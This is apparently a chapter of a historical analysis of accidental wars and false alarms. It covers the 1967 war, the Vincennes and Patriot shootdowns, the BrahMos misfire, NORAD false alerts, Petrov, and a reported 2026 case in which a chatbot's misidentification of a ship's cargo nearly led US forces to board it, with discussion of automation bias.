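Scheideler calls this an inadvertent war because neither Egypt nor Israel wanted one when the crisis began. That is probably true of the middle of May. It is harder to maintain for 22 May, because Nasser knew Israel had been saying for ten years that it would treat a closure of the straits as a cause for war. Scheideler also lists an overestimate of Egypt's strength among Nasser's reasons, the kind of optimism that Blainey says comes before wars.

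It is also unclear whether the false report was a mistake. Scheideler thinks the Soviet Union fed Egypt false information to serve its own ends without seeing the danger. Others suspect that someone in Moscow was too eager to pass on bad intelligence. If the report was a lie, the crisis was closer to a catalytic war, with Moscow as the third party, than to a war caused by malfunction.

Even so, the 1967 war is probably the best example among these cases of an accidental war in the broad sense. Without the report, Nasser would have had little reason to send his army into Sinai that May, and it is hard to see why Israel would have attacked Egypt in June if that army had not been there and the straits had stayed open.

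### When a correction comes too late

The errors at the Marco Polo Bridge and in Cairo both came to light early. Shimura was back with his company before the main fighting, and Fawzi reported from Damascus three weeks before the war. Neither correction helped much, because the errors had already caused troops to move. By the last week of May, Israeli leaders were worried about the Egyptian army on their border, not about what the Soviet Union had told Nasser, and correcting the Soviet report would not remove that army. In the Gulf of Tonkin, by contrast, a correction could have undone the error's effects at any time before the aircraft took off.

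The table covers three questions for each case. The answers in the second column are counterfactual judgements, and reasonable historians would disagree with some of them.

| Case | Would war probably have come without the incident? | What did the incident change? | Could leaders have stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk War, 1832 | Unclear; removal by force was likely | It ended the chance of a peaceful withdrawal | Yes, by accepting a surrender |
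| The *Maine*, 1898 | Probably | The date, and the time left for diplomacy | Yes, over 69 days |
| Marco Polo Bridge, 1937 | Probably, perhaps years later | The date and the place | Yes, by keeping to the local settlement |
| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | Probably | The first air strikes and the resolution in Congress | Yes, by waiting for daylight |
| False report, 1967 | Unclear; probably not that June | It brought Egypt's army into Sinai | Yes, most easily before the straits closed |

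In all five cases there was already a serious dispute over land or who should govern it, and at least one government had soldiers or warships nearby. The 1999 embassy bombing also killed people, but neither China nor the United States was close to war at the time. An incident seems to matter most to leaders who are already considering force, because it gives them a reason to act now and makes it harder for domestic opponents to object.

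Even when two countries had a deep quarrel, removing the incident might sometimes have prevented the war. Blainey's remark that rivals can live with tension for generations counts against sceptics who say the incident made no difference because war was coming anyway. Once a war has happened, its deeper causes look stronger than they did beforehand. The United States and the Soviet Union had a quarrel at least as deep as the one between Washington and Madrid, and if they had fought in 1962, historians would now be explaining why that war was inevitable.

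The date a war starts can matter even when the war was likely. In Japan, a few more years of peace might have changed the balance between Ishiwara and the officers who wanted to strike.

### What can be learned from counting wars

Even if the sceptics are right that no war has ever been accidental, we cannot infer from this how likely the next false alarm is to cause one. Reiter's figure is a share of wars, but estimating the danger of an alarm requires the share of alarms that led to war. Calculating that share would require a count of alarms, many of which governments keep secret.

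A long record of false alarms without a war can be compatible with a danger that few people would accept, particularly if the war might be nuclear. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there had been 100 serious false alarms and none had led to war. If each had independently carried a 3 per cent chance of war, the chance of getting through all 100 would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 per cent, which is lucky but believable. With a 1 per cent risk per alarm, the chance would be about 37 per cent, so a clean record would be unsurprising. At two alarms a year, that 1 per cent risk would mean one war every fifty years on average.

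The estimate also assumes that future alarms will resemble past ones. In most of the cases above, leaders had plenty of time. McKinley had more than two months, while Nasser, Eshkol and Konoe Fumimaro, Japan's prime minister in 1937, each had about three weeks. Johnson had the least time, roughly thirteen hours between the destroyers' first shots and the take-off of his aircraft, and he made the clearest mistake about what had happened. One case proves little, but the sceptics' evidence seems to come mostly from slow crises.

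Blainey's argument also rests on wars in which only people could order an attack. He could expect to find a decision behind each war because the armies he studied had hardly any autonomous weapons. (Mines come close, since they explode under whatever touches them.) If two autonomous weapons exchanged fire, nobody would have decided to fire the first shots, and his argument would apply only to what the two governments did next.

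## Automated weapons that fired in error, and what the states did next

American air-defence systems shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and two friendly aircraft in 2003, and in 2022 an Indian missile landed in Pakistan. No war followed any of these incidents. People decided to fire at the airliner and the first friendly aircraft, so neither weapon was acting autonomously, but they had only minutes to decide and relied on information from their consoles and colleagues.

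### The Vincennes: a correct computer and a mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was climbing at the start of a half-hour flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's civil and military aircraft shared.

Iran and Iraq were at war and both were attacking ships in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy had been escorting tankers since 1987. After Iraq attacked the American frigate *Stark* by mistake in May 1987, Washington told its captains that they need not wait to be shot at before firing. By July 1988 Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and American intelligence was warning of an attack over the 4 July weekend. On the morning of the shootdown, Iranian gunboats fired on the *Vincennes*'s helicopter, and the cruiser was fighting them when the airliner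 took off. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) places the cruiser in Iranian territorial waters, although the cruiser's radio warnings to the aircraft gave its position as international waters.

The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar and computers that tracks aircraft and matches weapons to targets. Aegis also records its data, so investigators could compare its recordings with the crew's memories, and the two differed on almost every important point. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report and comments by two officers senior to him.

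| | Aegis data | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | A civilian code throughout | A military code that Iranian F-14s used |
| Altitude | Climbing all the way to 13,500 feet | Descending; several men remembered about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Up to 450 knots |
| Route | Inside the air corridor, 3.4 nautical miles from its centre line | Turning into an attack position |

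The mistake about the code arose because the identification equipment did not follow its target. Aircraft answer radio queries with a code, and the *Vincennes*'s identification supervisor queried the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas. He then left his equipment set to that distance for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so he was still picking up signals from the airfield. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals further than normal, and a military aircraft on the ground probably answered with a military code. The supervisor announced an F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers. Aegis had never linked the military code to the airliner, but the label now looked like something the computer had produced.

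The altitude reports are harder to explain. They were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began calling out that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Towards the end he was reportedly yelling. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit one. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have read out the range, which was falling, as the altitude.

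Ding's *Machine Failing* describes another possibility, which Captain Kristen Dotterway reconstructed. The *Vincennes* had first tracked the airliner as number 4474. Aegis switched it to 4131, the number another American ship, the *Sides*, had given it, and 4474 passed to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then called up 4474 would have received the altitude of a plane that was descending. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships. But his own timeline has an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, and two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at about 445 or 450. The match may be a coincidence, since Fogarty traced the 7,800 feet to the wreck as it fell, and the men could have got the speeds then too.

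A better display might have exposed the error, whatever had caused it. The large screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its current altitude, which appeared as a number on smaller consoles. To tell whether a plane was climbing, an operator had to compare that number with an earlier one. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had pressed for an indicator of climb or descent. He recalls screaming at his boss about it, but the Aegis display was deployed without the indicator.

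Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats. One of his guns had fouled, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear sent gear falling around the control room. The airliner had left 27 minutes late, so the timetable the crew kept at hand did not help them identify it. An officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off, hoping for clearer evidence. Several of the radio warnings addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", and the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. The *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was not in the gunfight. Its captain judged that the same aircraft was no threat, and two of his crew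 took it for a pilgrimage flight.

Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on his computer, he "might not have engaged". The crew trusted one another over correct computer data, which is the opposite of automation bias. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the Navy had feared for weeks that Aegis would be blamed.

The two senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked the ship, and Rogers had almost no time to resolve his other uncertainties. Crist has the better argument, since Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an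 aircraft was not hostile.

The U.S. government expressed regret but disciplined nobody. It promised changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and said that Iran bore heavy responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Iran's government maintains that the United States recklessly shot down the plane after provoking Iranian forces, according to the encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*.

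Iran did not widen the war and was poorly placed to do so. The two navies had fought in April, when American forces sank or badly damaged two Iranian frigates and a patrol boat, and Iraq was winning on land. About two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire with Iraq. Some historians think the shootdown helped persuade Iran's leaders, who took it as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war against them.

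### The Patriot: aircraft that looked like missiles

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can classify and engage targets largely automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, and its crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they guarded. The crews had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

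In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer classified targets as anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and by the lack of a reply to its identification queries. Its programmers had allowed for the many types of these missiles in use around the world, not just those Iraq might have, so the criteria were very broad and the Tornado met them as it began its descent.

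A reply from the Tornado's transponder would have prevented the shot, but none came. Investigators thought the transponder's power had probably failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The missile battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.

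The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". That is fair, but most of the causes he listed resulted from choices people had made before the Tornado appeared on the screen.

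Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it with a missile. No one was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars operating close together had tracked the same aircraft, and their pulses had generated a false ballistic missile track.

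The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in a month in which the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles. The Patriots shot down two aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But the batteries fired so seldom that those two made up 18 per cent of their engagements (two out of 11), according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. (Ding includes the F-16 and gets three out of 12.) When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a system that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about a large share of the targets it identifies. On a tense border in peacetime the share is higher still, because there are no enemy missiles and every track the computer classifies as one is an error.

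The Board also said operators had been trained to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, and it recommended giving them more control. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the operators' other skills.

Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a person who must approve each shot works as a fail-safe. An autonomous weapon that malfunctions could keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition, and others with the same software could fail in the same way at the same time. The argument is sound for a weapon that fires repeatedly, but a single shot that people had approved killed the Tornado's crew. The Patriot crew had one minute to decide, saw a misleading symbol and were used to trusting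 the machine, so they could contribute little to the decision.

Britain did not have to ask whether the United States had meant to kill its airmen, because the two countries were fighting on the same side and British investigators had the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from American witnesses. The investigators also praised the US Army's cooperation. If the battery had hit an Iranian aircraft that had strayed over Kuwait, Iran would have had to judge American intentions without that evidence, and would have remembered Flight 655.

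### BrahMos: a missile that crossed a nuclear border

On 9 March 2022 the Indian air force accidentally launched a BrahMos, a cruise missile that flies at almost three times the speed of sound. Pakistan's military said it detected the missile inside India at 6.43 p.m. and watched it turn towards the border. The missile travelled about 124 kilometres over Pakistan in under four minutes and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody.

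India said nothing publicly for two days. Pakistan's military described the flight at a press conference on 10 March, and the next day India's defence ministry announced that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused an accidental firing. It called the incident deeply regrettable and ordered an inquiry. In August the air force instead attributed the firing to three officers who had departed from standard operating procedures, and said the government had dismissed them. One of the three challenged his dismissal in court, arguing that he had been trained in maintenance, not operations.

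India first blamed the equipment, then blamed human error with a weapon that worked, which would mean the incident was not a malfunction. The first statement was not necessarily a lie, since the ministry made it before the inquiry had finished, but the change gave Pakistan a reason to doubt both explanations.

Pakistan summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad, asked why India had not informed it at once, and demanded a joint investigation, which India did not grant. Pakistan later rejected the dismissals as inadequate. It did not retaliate, and Prime Minister Imran Khan said publicly that Pakistan could have responded but had shown restraint.

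Several circumstances made Pakistan's restraint easier. There was only one missile, and by the time Pakistan had to choose a response, the wreckage showed that it had been unarmed. Pakistan could not have known this from radar. The missile also crossed airspace that airliners use, and it was luck that it hit none of them and killed no one on the ground.

India and Pakistan were also not in a crisis when India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan in March 2022. In May 2025 they fought for four days, and India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. A missile launched by accident during that fighting would have looked like part of the attack, and hardly anyone would have believed India if it had called the launch a mistake.

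### Drones that crossed into NATO countries in 2025

Russia and Ukraine, in their war, both jam satellite navigation or transmit false signals, and long-range drones that rely on satellite navigation can end up in a third country. On 24 August 2025 a drone crashed and exploded in a field in south-eastern Estonia. Estonian officials thought that it was probably a Ukrainian drone bound for a target in Russia and that Russian jamming might have diverted it. Estonia investigated and continued to support Ukraine.

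On the night of 9 September about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and allied aircraft shot down several of them. Russia said it had planned no strikes on Polish territory. Its ally Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course and that it had warned Poland they were coming. The Polish military confirmed receiving the warning. President Trump suggested the incursion could have been a mistake, but Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, publicly disagreed.

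The number of drones is the best argument for Tusk's view that the incursion was deliberate, because 20 drones are very unlikely to have strayed through unrelated faults. It is not conclusive, because Russia launched some 400 drones at Ukraine that night and jamming can divert many at once. Poland still treated the incursion as deliberate, but did not attack Russia. It asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can invoke when it feels threatened, and the alliance sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern border.

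Estonia and Poland interpreted a stray drone according to who had sent it. No one was killed in either country, and Poland had a further reason for caution, because a military response could have drawn a nuclear-armed alliance into a war with Russia. Believing that the other side acted on purpose is evidently not enough to start a war when the damage is small and the adversary is dangerous.

### Why such accidents happen

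According to normal accidents theory, some failures are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that a small fault spreads before anyone can intervene. The remedies conflict, because central control helps operators respond quickly, but handling unfamiliar faults takes people on the spot who understand the machine and are free to improvise. Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons and concludes that testing can make failures rarer but can never rule them out.

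The F/A-18 case fits this theory best. Each radar was working properly, and the false missile appeared because they were operating near one another. Dotterway's reconstruction of the *Vincennes* case would also fit, but a warning whenever the computer changed a track number would have dealt with that problem, so it was hardly inevitable.

Scholars of high reliability organisations are more hopeful. They study places such as the US Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines, which handle dangerous technology with few accidents, and attribute this record to experienced operators, a habit of learning from mistakes, and a willingness to let whoever knows most take charge. If India's inquiry was right, the BrahMos launch fits this account well, since a crew that followed its procedures would not have fired. The *Vincennes* had weaknesses of this kind too. The officer coordinating air defence was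 inexperienced, and a colleague said that the tactical officer used his screen for sticky notes. But a better organisation would have struggled to save the Tornado, because even an excellent crew would have had one minute, no transponder reply and a computer that had classified the aircraft as a missile.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding argues that both theories start too late, once the weapon is in service. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions come at the concept stage. American forces have usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials fix the requirements first, contractors then design and build the system, and its users try it only near the end. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the Aegis requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

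Ding describes three ways this causes accidents. Designers produce displays that confuse people in combat, they fail to learn how soldiers will really use the system, and when testing reveals a danger, changing the design is by then too slow and expensive. His example of unexpected use is a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia in 1991, whose clock error grew the longer the computer ran. Engineers knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the system for so long without restarting it. The battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers.

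The Tornado is the strongest of his cases. Pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. The identification system had performed poorly in exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Operational tests had shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, yet the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in the operators' training. The interaction was foreseeable, and the crew could not have compensated for it that night.

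Ding's explanation of the *Vincennes* is only partly convincing. The government auditors who criticised the testing of Aegis had finished their interviews months before the shootdown, so their criticism was not hindsight. But a climb indicator would not have corrected the false F-14 label, and an operator who overlooked a rising number on his console might have overlooked an arrow too. Design, organisation and the gun battle all seem to have been necessary for the error, and the *Sides*, which was not in the gun battle, assessed the aircraft correctly. Too little is public about the BrahMos launcher to test Ding's theory, although a design that lets a slip during maintenance fire a missile is reason to ask whether the theory applies.

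By contrast, Ding cites the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The Air Force had developed it in short cycles with its users, and when it faltered under the load, engineers repaired it within 12 hours. The example is encouraging, but it covers only 17 days and a planning tool whose failure might have diverted a transport plane. Ding also doubts that constant revision would suit nuclear command systems.

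Official inquiries rarely trace the causes of accidents as far back as Ding does. He counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the 153 pages of the *Vincennes* investigation and none to RCA. After 2003 the Army changed the Patriot's software and displays, but in Ding's view it did not change how it buys such systems.

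## False machine warnings and what stopped them

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had one minute to decide and no second source of information. People who watch for a nuclear attack may also have only minutes, but they normally have more than one kind of sensor. In the United States of the late 1970s, satellites looked for the heat of a missile's engine just after launch, and radars on the ground then tracked the missile. Because the two detect different physical effects, a fault in one should not appear in the other. Senators Hart and Goldwater, whom the Armed Services Committee had asked to investigate a series of false alarms, call this cross-check a critical part of the design in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

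Four command posts watched for an attack. NORAD, an American and Canadian command in Colorado, judged whether one was under way. Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the Pentagon's command centre and its reserve in Maryland. When the data looked ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts held a telephone call known as a missile display conference. If the threat still seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

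From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held more than 3,700 routine missile display conferences and another 147 about detections that might have been threatening. They also held four threat assessment conferences, but no missile attack conferences.

The earliest of the four took place at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call. According to Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a radar on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

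### November 1979: test data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, and people still tell the story that way. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed over to the live warning display. NORAD's commander, General Hartinger, wrote in a letter published by the National Security Archive that his staff could not reproduce the failure after four months of tests. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

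The test data ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, and the same picture appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that this warning was more convincing than earlier false ones because the simulation depicted a plausible all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos, which nobody could dismiss from the numbers alone.

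Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went to the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear force had raised its alert. Brown had an interest in making the incident look small, but he wrote this in a secret memorandum to the president.

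In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski a memorandum from Brown that explains how the alarm ended. SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD's computers, and within 60 seconds their officers noticed that the direct data did not match the data from the computers. The satellites and radars were working. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had not detected any of the 200 or more submarine missiles that the screens showed on their way. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

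According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. In a headline, the National Security Archive also gives eight minutes but says NORAD concluded that an attack "was underway". That claim is hard to reconcile with the other two accounts, or with the fact that no missile attack conference was held.

The best-known story about this alarm may actually describe the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning on 9 November and told him that some 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was one minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) also places the call in November, but Kimball (2019), another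 version of the same article, dates it to June. The evidence favours June, because that alarm began at 2.26 a.m. in Washington and lasted half an hour, long enough for three telephone calls, and the screens showed the numbers 200, 220 and 2,020.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the November alarm and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Brown, however, told Carter that the warning system was fundamentally sound because it corrected errors before they could spread.

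### June 1980: a chip that typed twos

Seven months later, NORAD's equipment produced three false warnings in ten days. NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by sending them a constant stream of test messages. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began to fail and randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

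On 28 May SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the reserve command post's showed 9,000. Nobody acted. On 3 June SAC saw two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, many more. It telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Even so, in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because bombers on the ground need every minute to escape. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, adds that SAC took such steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous.

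NORAD's own screens stayed clear throughout because their data came by another route. That was reassuring, but it also meant that NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else. Within minutes, all the command posts concluded that the warning was false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern an attack would produce, and the numbers differed between command posts.

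It still took 33 minutes to end the alert. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Under standing procedures, such a conference also signaled the Pacific Command to ready its airborne command post. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

NORAD then installed a software change to catch the error if it recurred. The change failed to catch it on 6 June, so SAC's crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater attribute this alarm to a deliberate attempt to reproduce the fault by running the computers in the same configuration. NORAD assessed the warning almost at once this time, and SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes.

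The repeated failures worried Brown more than the November alarm had. He told Carter that they "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that the situation was very serious. He feared that people might believe a false alarm or ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater, who had a similar concern, noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts had decided the data were wrong, and asked whether the same people could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first.

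NORAD replaced the string of zeros with a message that could not be mistaken for an attack warning, and added a display of everything it sent out. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their bombers. This last change was probably the most valuable, because the check now came before the reaction. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 1981 that the changes should prevent both years' errors from recurring. But GAO (1985) testified four years later that false events had continued.

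### September 1983: five missiles and one sensor

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then signalled four more launches. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty in the bunker south of Moscow. Relations were much worse than in 1979, because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier.

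Petrov told his superiors within a few minutes that the warning was a false alarm. His reasons are known publicly mostly from his own later accounts. He thought the United States would start a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five, and he distrusted the satellite system, which had only recently entered service. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glow of rocket engines.

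In the American cases, officers could compare the warning with other sensors from the start, but Petrov could not. Soviet radars could not have detected missiles from the United States until the missiles rose above the horizon, roughly 15 minutes after launch, so the lack of radar contact before then was not evidence of a false alarm. He had to judge the warning by its content, and he doubted it because it showed only a few missiles and he expected a real attack to be full-scale. This reasoning was sensible but not conclusive. An attacker might begin with a few missiles aimed at command posts, and in November 1979 the same reasoning would have led to the wrong conclusion, because the false attack looked full-scale.

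Petrov was not the only safeguard against nuclear war, though people sometimes say he prevented one by himself. If he had passed the warning on as real, his superiors, the general staff and the Soviet leader would still have had to act on it. The radars would also have detected no missiles when they should have become visible, with perhaps ten or fifteen minutes to spare. Petrov certainly prevented a situation in which frightened leaders had to wait for the radars to show that no missiles were coming.

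### The Chinese cargo ship of 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US armed forces claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

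Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command had information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst entered it into a chatbot, which combined published sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard-format report and sent it out.

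Commanders treated the analyst's report like any other. They planned to intercept and board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air while armed personnel got ready. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found out how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation, so the ship sailed on.

Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that the account rests on unnamed sources, four for the plan to intercept the ship and only two for the preparations to board it. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. A Defense Department official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations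 and is committed to rigorous checking. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* adds that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had not responded either. No public confirmation or denial seems to have followed by early October. Coverage in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, relied on academics rather than officials.

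One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", and some outlets went further. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* said the United States nearly attacked the ship, although the plan was to board it. Boarding it would have been serious and could have led to a fight on deck. In an earlier case, in 1993, the United States wrongly suspected another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found nothing. China was furious but did not use force. Boarding a ship without consent during a war would have been more dangerous, but several more decisions would have had to follow before it led to a war with China.

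If war had followed, it would have been accidental in the broad sense. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* also reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before.

| Alarm | Fault | How far it went | What exposed it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Simulated attack on live screens | Fighters and the president's command aircraft took off | Satellites and radars showed no missiles | Doubts within a minute; judged false in six to eight |
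| 3 June 1980 | A chip put twos into test messages | Bomber crews started engines; the Pacific command aircraft took off | No sensor data behind the numbers, which also varied from post to post | Doubts within minutes; alert over after 33 |
| September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Petrov's superiors, as a false alarm | Petrov's judgement, then silent radars | A few minutes; about 15 for the radars |
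| Spring 2026 | A chatbot misidentified cargo | Aircraft in the air, boarding party getting ready | Officials looked at how the report was made | Not public |

### Why the chatbot's error got so far

Automation bias leads people to miss problems that a machine does not flag, or to follow the machine when it is wrong. In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and others with none. The volunteers with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when that advice contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct. The volunteers without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

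The officers who handled the alarms of 1979 and 1980 showed little of this bias. They had practice doubting their equipment, since harmless events set off several conferences a day, and NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that a computer or communications fault sent out false information two or three times a year. The chip's errors were also easy to recognize because totals jumped from 2 to 200 for no reason. A chatbot's mistakes are harder to notice because a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one, and someone who has seen it give many good answers has little reason to question the next.

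Automation bias probably explains the analyst's mistake but not the commanders', because as far as is known they had no idea that a machine had drawn the conclusion. They trusted a familiar kind of document, one whose readers can reasonably assume that a trained person has weighed the sources. They lacked the report's provenance, the record of where its claims came from and what people or machines had done to them. Once AI had put the chatbot's answer into the standard form, nothing on the page distinguished it from an analyst's judgement. The NSA translation of August 1964 had similarly reached Washington without its analysts' doubts.

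The missing provenance also hid how little evidence there was. A claim that draws on both published material and intercepted communications seems to be supported by two sources. Here a single chatbot had made one inference from both, so the two could not check each other as satellites and radars do. Asking another analyst would have helped only if they had gone back to the manifest. If both analysts had asked the same chatbot, they might well have received the same wrong answer and taken it for confirmation.

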